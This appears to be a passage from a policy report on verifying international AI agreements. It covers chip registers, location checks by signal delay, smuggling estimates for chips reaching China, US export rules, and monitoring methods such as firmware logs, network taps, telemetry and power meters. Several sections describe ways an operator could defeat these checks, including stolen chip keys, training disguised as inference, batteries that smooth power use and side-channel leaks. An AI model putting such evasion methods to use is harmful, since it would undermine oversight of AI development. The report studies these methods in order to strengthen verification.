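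Most proposals focus on the steps after manufacture. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven include a register of chip locations but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without such inspections, the register would depend on the chipmakers' own production figures.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also report its own location. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby:

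1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The server uses the chip's matching public key to check the signature, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server works out the greatest distance from which the reply could have come.

If the round trip takes time *t*, of which the chip needs *p* to sign the number, and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* is at most

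*d* = *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away by fibre. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would raise this limit only to 1,500 km. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Narrowing this down would require servers in several places.

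Real networks are slower, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. A reply that took 40 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 4,000 km, even if it was nearby. The method therefore works best where trusted servers are close to the chips. It can show that a chip is in roughly the right region, which is often enough for export controls, but not that it is still in a particular building.

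A smuggler with a chip in China could not hide its location by routing the messages through a computer in Malaysia, because fetching the signature from China would add a detectable delay. But if the smuggler extracted the chip's private key and copied it to the computer in Malaysia, that computer could sign the replies itself. They would arrive on time while the chip worked in China, and the register would show nothing wrong.

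If every chip has its own key, a stolen key compromises only one chip. The greater danger is a cheap technique that works on every chip of the same model. H100s already have a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by the most capable governments. They estimate that chips with better protection are at least two years away.

A faster option is to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip and enclose the two in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one or two years to develop and perhaps another year to produce and install. Technicians would have to find every chip and get access to it. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not built a secret way into the processor.

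If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would still have to find out why. It might have broken, its owner might have unplugged it, or it might be running in a secret cluster without an internet connection.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

No international register of AI chips exists, and the best public substitute is a set of estimates from Epoch AI. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's statement that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data centre revenue. It uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among those customers, checks the result against their capital spending and converts the revenue into numbers of chips. The estimates also cover chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

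Koopmanschap and Barten quote a world total of 20.2 million "chips" from this data. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

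Epoch AI puts the share of the five largest American cloud and internet companies at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The approximate breakdown below combines this with the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten quote.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| Other companies that Epoch AI tracks by name | 1.4 million | 7% |
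| Chinese customers | 1.1 million | 6% |
| "Other" | 3.4 million | 17% |

Epoch AI therefore cannot assign about a sixth of the world's AI computing to a particular company or to China. Its *AI Chip Owners* says only that this share belongs to customers outside its main categories. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that further work would identify many of these owners, and so put the number of untraced chips at about a million.

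The figures show who owns the chips, but not who uses them or where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Even with a perfect list of owners, inspectors would have to find out which buildings hold the chips.

The total is also out of date. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article about Epoch AI's more recent estimates, reports that the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to nearly 33 million by mid-2026.

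Capacity for running AI agents grew even faster, by 4.6 times, because newer chips are better suited to that work. Epoch AI estimates from a theoretical model that one Nvidia GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200, a much larger gap than the difference in their peak speeds. A limit in H100-equivalents would therefore underrate newer chips if it was meant to restrict inference. However, in a test with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the speed the model predicted.

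Even a 1% error in a worldwide count of 20 million chips would be 200,000 chips, twice as many as xAI's first Colossus cluster had. To be sure that no more than 10,000 were missing, inspectors would have to account for 99.95% of the stock. They could do that for chips registered at the factory, but not for an opening inventory based only on sales estimates.

If every new chip were registered from now on, unregistered chips would make up a shrinking share of the total. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and better training methods would meanwhile let their owners do more with them.

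### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

American export controls have already tested a weak form of chip tracking. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, and it excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

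Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, that were alleged in indictments and press investigations to be missing or diverted from legal supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased the result to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the total.

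The second estimate starts with the Chinese black market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Estimate of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
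| From diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From black-market sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Earlier ChinaTalk estimate | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Suppose the known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents to China. The total would then be 1.3 million if investigators had found 10% of all smuggling, 520,000 if they had found 25%, and about 160,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch AI chose its central figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives the upper end of the range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

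Two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. If either turned out to be much smaller than investigators believe, the estimate would fall considerably.

The estimates are also not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI took much of the method for its black-market estimate from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk built on the same study. Some of the same chips probably appear in both of Epoch AI's estimates. Averaging the two narrowed the confidence interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

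Even so, the evidence suggests that smuggling is not trivial. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that sent most of them on to China. They state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025 alone.

According to the indictment, the buyer did not have enough space to store or use the servers it ordered. The same kind of clue exposed Al Hakam. A register that required buyers to say where they would install their chips might have revealed the problem before most of the servers left.

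A single visit may not be enough to establish where chips end up. A Chinese broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still lists the chips, equivalent to 2,400 H100s, among those that smugglers allegedly diverted.

Export controls are a hard test of chip tracking because China never agreed to them and selling the restricted chips there is not illegal. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers could help enforce it, but their help would be worth little if the Chinese government were itself running a secret project.

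*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, makes two separate estimates of the computing available to China, one from the supply of chips and the other from what Chinese AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is within a factor of ten of the truth.

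### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has data centres in Malaysia. Epoch AI quotes press reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The balance is simple, because a new company starts with no chips:

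136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for

That is 37% of the imports, far too much to be a counting error. Epoch AI thinks most of the missing chips were recent Blackwell models, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They were worth about $1.7 billion at the maker's prices.

The balance does not show where the chips went. Some may have been in warehouses or in transit, and Megaspeed may have sold others legally. The two totals may also refer to slightly different dates. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. By November 2026 the US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

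With a register, investigators would have had 50,000 serial numbers to look for as well as a total. They could have asked Megaspeed to show them specific chips, and finding any one of them in a Chinese data centre would have been evidence of smuggling. Location checks might also have shown which chips were still in Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a law that would require some tracking of exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December, the last of the congressional leaders who had to approve the move agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress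 still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for decades.

The act would tell the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips that go abroad. The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) would let the department choose inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. These methods differ enormously in strength, and company statements are weak because a company willing to smuggle chips will also be willing to sign a false one.

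*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises two objections to the version of the bill that the House committee passed. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which may give owners time to prepare unless the audits are random or at very short notice. It also gives the department a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about notice is sound, and the department could address it in its regulations.

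In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but a few weeks later it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits.

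Nvidia's announcement is good evidence that chips can be tracked when customers cooperate. It provides little evidence that tracking would work if customers had the chips in their own building and wanted to spoof the software.

The act has a large gap as a model for an international agreement because it applies only to American chips abroad. Most of the world's AI computing belongs to American companies, and much of it is in the United States, where a rival government would also want to count the chips.

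### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's rule on linked data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates chips by who uses them as well as where they go. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, issued the rule.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Because the threshold is based on computing power instead of the number of chips, it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips become faster.

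The rule also requires exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its own clients, including who ultimately owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the department will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such clients have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

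Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if someone reports the shipments to the department each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with sites in Malaysia, would presumably have needed licences for its imports. But a licence shows only where a chip is supposed to go, so someone still has to check later that it is there.

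Malaysia may provide part of that check. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. American officials could compare those figures with exporters' records, so they would not have to rely on the buyer for both sets of figures.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover computing provided as a service, and it had supported a bill to let it regulate such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the authority it now claims. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence bill, includes provisions on remote access that might settle the question.

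Finally, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop shows its customers. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The same chips can also train language models, so an official checking a claim to this exemption would need to know what the chips were computing. Neither a serial number nor a location signal can show that.

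## Can an inspector tell what a cluster is computing?

A register could show that a hall had held the same 10,000 AI chips all month, but not whether the operator had used them to train a model or to answer customers' questions, because the same chips can do either. An inspector could not tell by walking past the racks, and the operator could fake anything shown on a screen.

Researchers have proposed two ways to find out what a cluster is computing. The operator can declare what its chips computed, and inspectors can check the declaration by repeating some of the work. Or inspectors can measure something physical, usually the chips' power use, and infer the workload from it.

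### Logs kept by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that many later ones build on. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) Training keeps changing a model's parameters, also called weights, so a copy of the weights works as a fingerprint of the run that produced them. The scheme uses these fingerprints as follows:

1. From time to time, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) logs a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
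2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs.
4. For each snapshot, the operator has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.
5. The two sides check, by re-running parts of the training, that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

The operator can keep the snapshots and transcripts secret by showing inspectors only their hashes. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. Handing over a hash therefore commits the operator to the file without revealing it, so the operator cannot later substitute a less incriminating one.

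Inspectors could learn much more this way than the size of a run. Shavit suggests rules on the training data, the share of reinforcement learning, or how well the finished model does in tests of dangerous skills.

The scheme fails if the operator can replace the firmware. Each chip would need to attest to its firmware by signing a statement of what it is running, using a private key that the operator cannot extract. Location checks depend on the same kind of key. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that attested monitoring firmware still does not exist.

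### Taps on the cables

A more recent design avoids trusting the chips at all. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes recording what goes in and out of a group of chips with network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. The system would work like this:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure that data can enter or leave only through the tapped cables.
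2. The tap computes a hash of each block of traffic and sends it to the inspectors. The operator sees the same signal and can confirm that nothing else left the building.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a list of what each stretch of it was, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.
4. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into a small trusted cluster on the site.
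5. The trusted cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the result with what the chips sent out.
6. Inspectors receive a verdict but never see the data.

Taps can be placed close to the chips or further out. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a tap for every chip, which would log random samples of the data going in and out. Taps further out are less useful because they show less of what individual chips do. Cankaya, however, prefers to tap the outer cables because they carry the questions and answers, while the traffic between chips is much heavier and hard to interpret on its own.

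Taps on the outer cables make it hard for an operator to get the results of a secret workload out, though they do not stop the operator from running one. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that also rewrites the timing and the unused fields of each message, since an operator could hide a signal in either. Some data would still leak, for example through radio waves or power lines, but Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep the leakage below a few kilobits a second.

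How much this leak matters depends on what the operator wants to smuggle out. At one kilobit a second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 200 years to transmit. But at 17 bits per token, the same leak could carry nearly 60 tokens of text a second, faster than most people read. The taps are therefore a strong defence against the theft of a secretly trained model but a weaker one against secret inference.

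Re-running the work is hard because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If small differences were normal, inspectors could not tell an honest declaration from a false one. So the operator would have to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it split the work between chips and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya reports exact reruns of answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

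Training is harder to verify. A critic replying to Cankaya's draft accepted that exact reruns of inference are practical, but argued that a training run depends on so many programs that any update could stop a rerun from matching the original. Cankaya would start with inference and test finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This is a serious limitation for any agreement that restricts only training.

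The same critic pointed out that an operator could hide cheating among false alarms. A mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug, and inspectors who had investigated fifty harmless mismatches might accept the next one without investigating it. Cankaya agrees that the two sides would need a procedure for settling such cases but has not worked one out.

Network taps are ordinary equipment. Frankfurt's stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. The secure version has not yet been built, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

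### How many segments to re-run

Suppose an operator's log divides the year's work into equal segments and 1% of them are false. Under the sampling formula, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

An operator with 200,000 H100s has about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are available), so 1% is about 17.5 million. At the speed Meta reached, training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 26 million chip-hours, or 1.5% of the total. If the operator disguised such a run in its log, 300 checks would have a 99% chance of hitting part of it. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.04%, and inspectors would need about 7,500 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it, which is feasible if a computer does the checking.

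Sampling cannot find work that the operator left out of the log. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses this with compute accounting. The operator logs what every chip did, inspectors verify the log, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Larger clusters need more complete records. The table gives the share of chip-hours that the operator must account for each month before inspectors can rule out a hidden run at Meta's speed.

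| H100s in the cluster | Chip-hours in 30 days | To rule out 10^24 FLOP | To rule out a run like Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 720,000 | 4% | None, because the cluster is too small |
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 90% | None, because the cluster is too small |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 99% | 63% |
| 1 million | 720 million | 99.9% | 96% |

Few operators could account for 99.9% of their chip-hours. Chips break down, wait for data or stand idle at night while customers sleep, and the operator would have to prove that chips reported as idle were idle. One approach is to fill their memory with random data supplied by the inspectors, leaving no room for a model, and then demand pieces of it without warning. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the answer comes from that chip's memory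 and not from another machine nearby, which to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has yet shown how to do.

Accounting is easier for a low limit on cluster size than for a low limit on training. One drawback of moving chips into fewer, larger data centres, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, is that a 1% gap in each building's records would hide many more of them.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running declared work requires a computer, and neither side can safely let the other control it. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has proposed a mutually verified data centre to solve this problem.

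The operator has to load its model, code and customers' data into the machine. If a rival government owns the machine, the operator may be giving away its most valuable secrets. But if the operator controls the machine, the operator could program it to report a match every time. The check therefore works only if the inspectors trust the verdict and the operator trusts that the machine will reveal nothing else.

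Scher and Thiergart call building a machine that satisfies both "a tall order". Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

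Cankaya therefore suggests using at least three machines, one each from the operator, the inspectors and a third party, with different hardware and software. All three would receive the same data, and a result could leave only if their results matched. Fast commercial AI chips could do the heavy computation even if nobody trusted them. They would receive the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, so a sabotaged chip would lack the information needed to reproduce a false declared answer.

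The installation might fit into three server racks, so it would be much easier to guard than a data centre. It would also need much stricter guarding, because it would hold a rival's secrets and a leak of even a few bits could matter, whereas a leak that small from the main cluster is harmless. Arms controllers have built similar devices that analysed the radiation from a nuclear warhead and showed the inspector only whether the warhead had passed.

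Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the trusted machine. They let an operator prove that a model produced a certain answer without revealing the model or the question, but they are extremely slow. In one test, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

Sampling reduces this problem. Cankaya considers an operator that has 200,000 chips, answers 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 of the chips for proofs. Those 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. That limit would still allow nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day. Each proof would also take longer for a larger model, and current proofs do not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

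### What a chip's own sensors reveal

Measuring the chips from outside could avoid most of these difficulties, because it does not require anyone to hand over a model. This is possible because training uses energy differently from inference. Inference only computes the model's predictions, while training also works backwards from each prediction to find how the parameters should change, and then updates them.

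Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this difference in readings that Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) already provide. They recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without slowing the chips down. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to the B200, on machines with up to eight GPUs. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into training and other work.

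The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that did not contain training, so checking each of 10,000 chips used only to answer questions once would produce about 300 false alarms. Inspectors could set it to flag fewer recordings, but they would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds they developed 20 families of disguise, which slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference or imitated other kinds of work. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new disguises. Before any retraining it missed some disguises completely, but once it had been trained on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

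An inspector would mostly face disguises that nobody had seen before. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the classifier's training and tested it on that family. The classifier caught 92.2% of those disguises on average. (A later study gives 98.2% for this test, but in their paper that is the figure for all runs together.) In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of the classifier, and it caught only 43% to 87% of those it had not trained on.

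Training on several GPUs was easier to spot because the chips have to exchange data in a recognisable pattern. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs on machines with up to eight GPUs. This is encouraging, since large training runs use thousands of chips, but the result may not hold for clusters, which are much larger than an eight-GPU machine.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could report false readings or replay old ones from innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari write that the system would need sensors the operator cannot tamper with, a signature on every reading, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Together, these protections again amount to on-chip attestation. The readings are more immediately useful to a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing, because the customers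 do not control the machine.

### A clamp on the power cable

An inspector who cannot trust a chip's own readings can measure the current flowing into it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

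They made another 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They then tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed a lot of inference into training that changes only a small part of the model, and the classifier caught between 48% and 88% of those recordings.

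The two researchers then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters, which raised the figure to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule after seeing which disguise had worked, so the result does not show how well the rule would work against an operator who knew about it. The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower, depending on the disguise and the model.

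Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but recorded only the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. An operator who wanted to hide training would have to make it look exactly like the declared work. A classifier, by contrast, needs examples of forbidden work and may fail on a disguise that nobody thought of.

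The test used one H200, one small model with 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 27,000 false alarms a day. The estimate is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

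The method depends on an accurate reference recording of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one type of declared work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work, so they notice the mistake. Secret training by the operator during the recording is more dangerous because the monitor then treats training as normal and raises no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and occasionally test the monitor by running AI training of their own, preferably a kind that resembles the declared work.

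An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. If an agreement required operators to declare everything, an alarm would be a good reason to ask questions, much as an unlisted building would be under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on the cluster's main power supply would be far simpler to install than a probe on every chip, and it could pick up the rhythm of a large training run. The chips compute together and draw a lot of power, then exchange their results and draw less, repeating this cycle about once a second.

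In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a program that searches for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated power readings, because companies keep real ones secret. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

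They also simulated eight kinds of disguise at different strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 settings, the program still detected at least 95% of the runs. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work between one exchange and the next, and it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still detected at least 87% of these runs. Most of the runs it missed would have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted.

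With that disguise, a real but very small model also needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. The researchers describe this as expensive, and for a company it would be, but a government determined to train a forbidden model might well accept it. In Rahman's simulation of 625 small sites, the developer incurred a 6.6-fold penalty to stay hidden.

A battery between the meter and the chips could hide the rhythm more simply, since it could smooth out the power completely. Operators may install batteries for an innocent reason, because rapid swings in power can disturb the grid. Inspectors could put another meter between the battery and the chips.

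The program detects a rhythm, but things other than training can also produce one. A data centre might answer a large batch of stored questions in regular steps, or receive requests from a customer's program at fixed intervals. Software unrelated to AI can alternate between heavy computing and data exchange. The chips' own power management can also produce a rhythm. The researchers measured a regular fluctuation in an A100 about once every two to three seconds, which is within the range the program searches.

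Inspectors can average out random false alarms by watching for longer, but not false alarms caused by a regular workload. If an innocent program has the same rhythm as training, a day of data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Inspectors could list the known innocent rhythms for each site and ignore them, but an operator who saw the list could try to make training match one.

A similar problem arises if an agreement allows small training runs and bans large ones. An inspector can tell from the rhythm that training is happening, but can learn little from it about the size of the run.

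### Why total energy is a weak limit

Total energy might seem to provide the missing measure of size, because every operation uses some. In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues divide the energy that a machine uses in a given period into three parts:

*E* = *r*_d × *C*_d + *r*_h × *C*_h + *E*_0

Here *C*_d is the number of declared operations, *C*_h is the number of hidden ones, *r*_d and *r*_h are the energy that one operation of each kind takes, and *E*_0 is everything else, such as the power an idle chip draws. Inspectors can measure *E*, and the calculation assumes that they have confirmed *C*_d. But they know the other quantities only within a range, because the energy per operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. As far as energy goes, the most hidden work they cannot rule out is

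*C*_h = ((*r*_max − *r*_min) × *C*_d + Δ*E*_0) ÷ *r*_h

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, Δ*E*_0 is the uncertainty in everything else, and *r*_h is now the least energy that a hidden operation could take.

Suppose that a declared operation could take between 1 and 1.3 units of energy and that a hidden one takes 0.5. An operator who runs the declared work with as little energy as possible saves 0.3 units on each operation, enough for 0.6 hidden ones, without the meter showing anything unusual. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

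In measurements on A100 chips, an inspector who saw only the power reading could not have ruled out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the researchers measured capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a simpler format that runs faster. The 1.16 figure is a worst case that may not be achievable, but the researchers found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the capacity.

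The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors had much more information, including the results of re-running the declared work. Even that limit, if it applied to a cluster of 200,000 chips, would leave room for hidden work equal to almost 12,000 of them running full time. Power measurements are therefore much more useful alongside recomputation than in place of it.

### What each method exposes, and where it has worked

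None of these methods requires inspectors to read an operator's code or look at its models. They differ a good deal in what they reveal and what equipment they need.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Equipment | Furthest test in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts (Shavit) | Whether sampled logs match declared training | Chips with secure firmware, and a secure way to re-run training | Proposal |
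| Network taps and recomputation (Cankaya) | Hashes and a verdict on sampled work | Taps, guards and a trusted cluster on site | Exact reruns of a small model's answers |
| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Each chip's power, temperature and activity | Software, plus secure firmware if the operator might cheat | Machines with up to eight GPUs |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Each chip's detailed use of current | A probe and recorder at the chip | One H200 |
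| Site power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | The rhythm of the whole site | One meter on the main supply | Simulation |

The current probe may reveal more than an operator would like. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used such physical signals to work out a model's design and parameters and to reconstruct users' text. Inspectors could reduce the risk by taking fewer readings. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many.

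The evidence from working data centres is limited to operators who were not hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues, which found consistent differences in power use between training and inference across Microsoft's Azure cloud. That supports the basic idea on real equipment at a large scale, but the tests with disguised workloads used at most eight GPUs or a simulation. A trial on a few thousand chips, with one team hiding a training run and another looking for it, would show much more about whether the methods could support an agreement.

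## Would rival states accept these checks?

Even a method that passed such a trial would need a government's permission to operate in its data centres. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often have a sound reason to refuse, because the access that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival.

### Why arms control is rare

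Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing on limits. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

They model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving aside the discount that states apply to future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if

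(λ + *τ*(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the state gains from success compared with being caught, *k* is the cost of the effort, and *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

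More decisive weapons require closer monitoring. Suppose a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period and costs 1 unit, and the agreement saves 20. If success is worth 50 units, monitoring has to catch at least 11% of efforts per period. If success is worth 100, it has to catch at least 39%.

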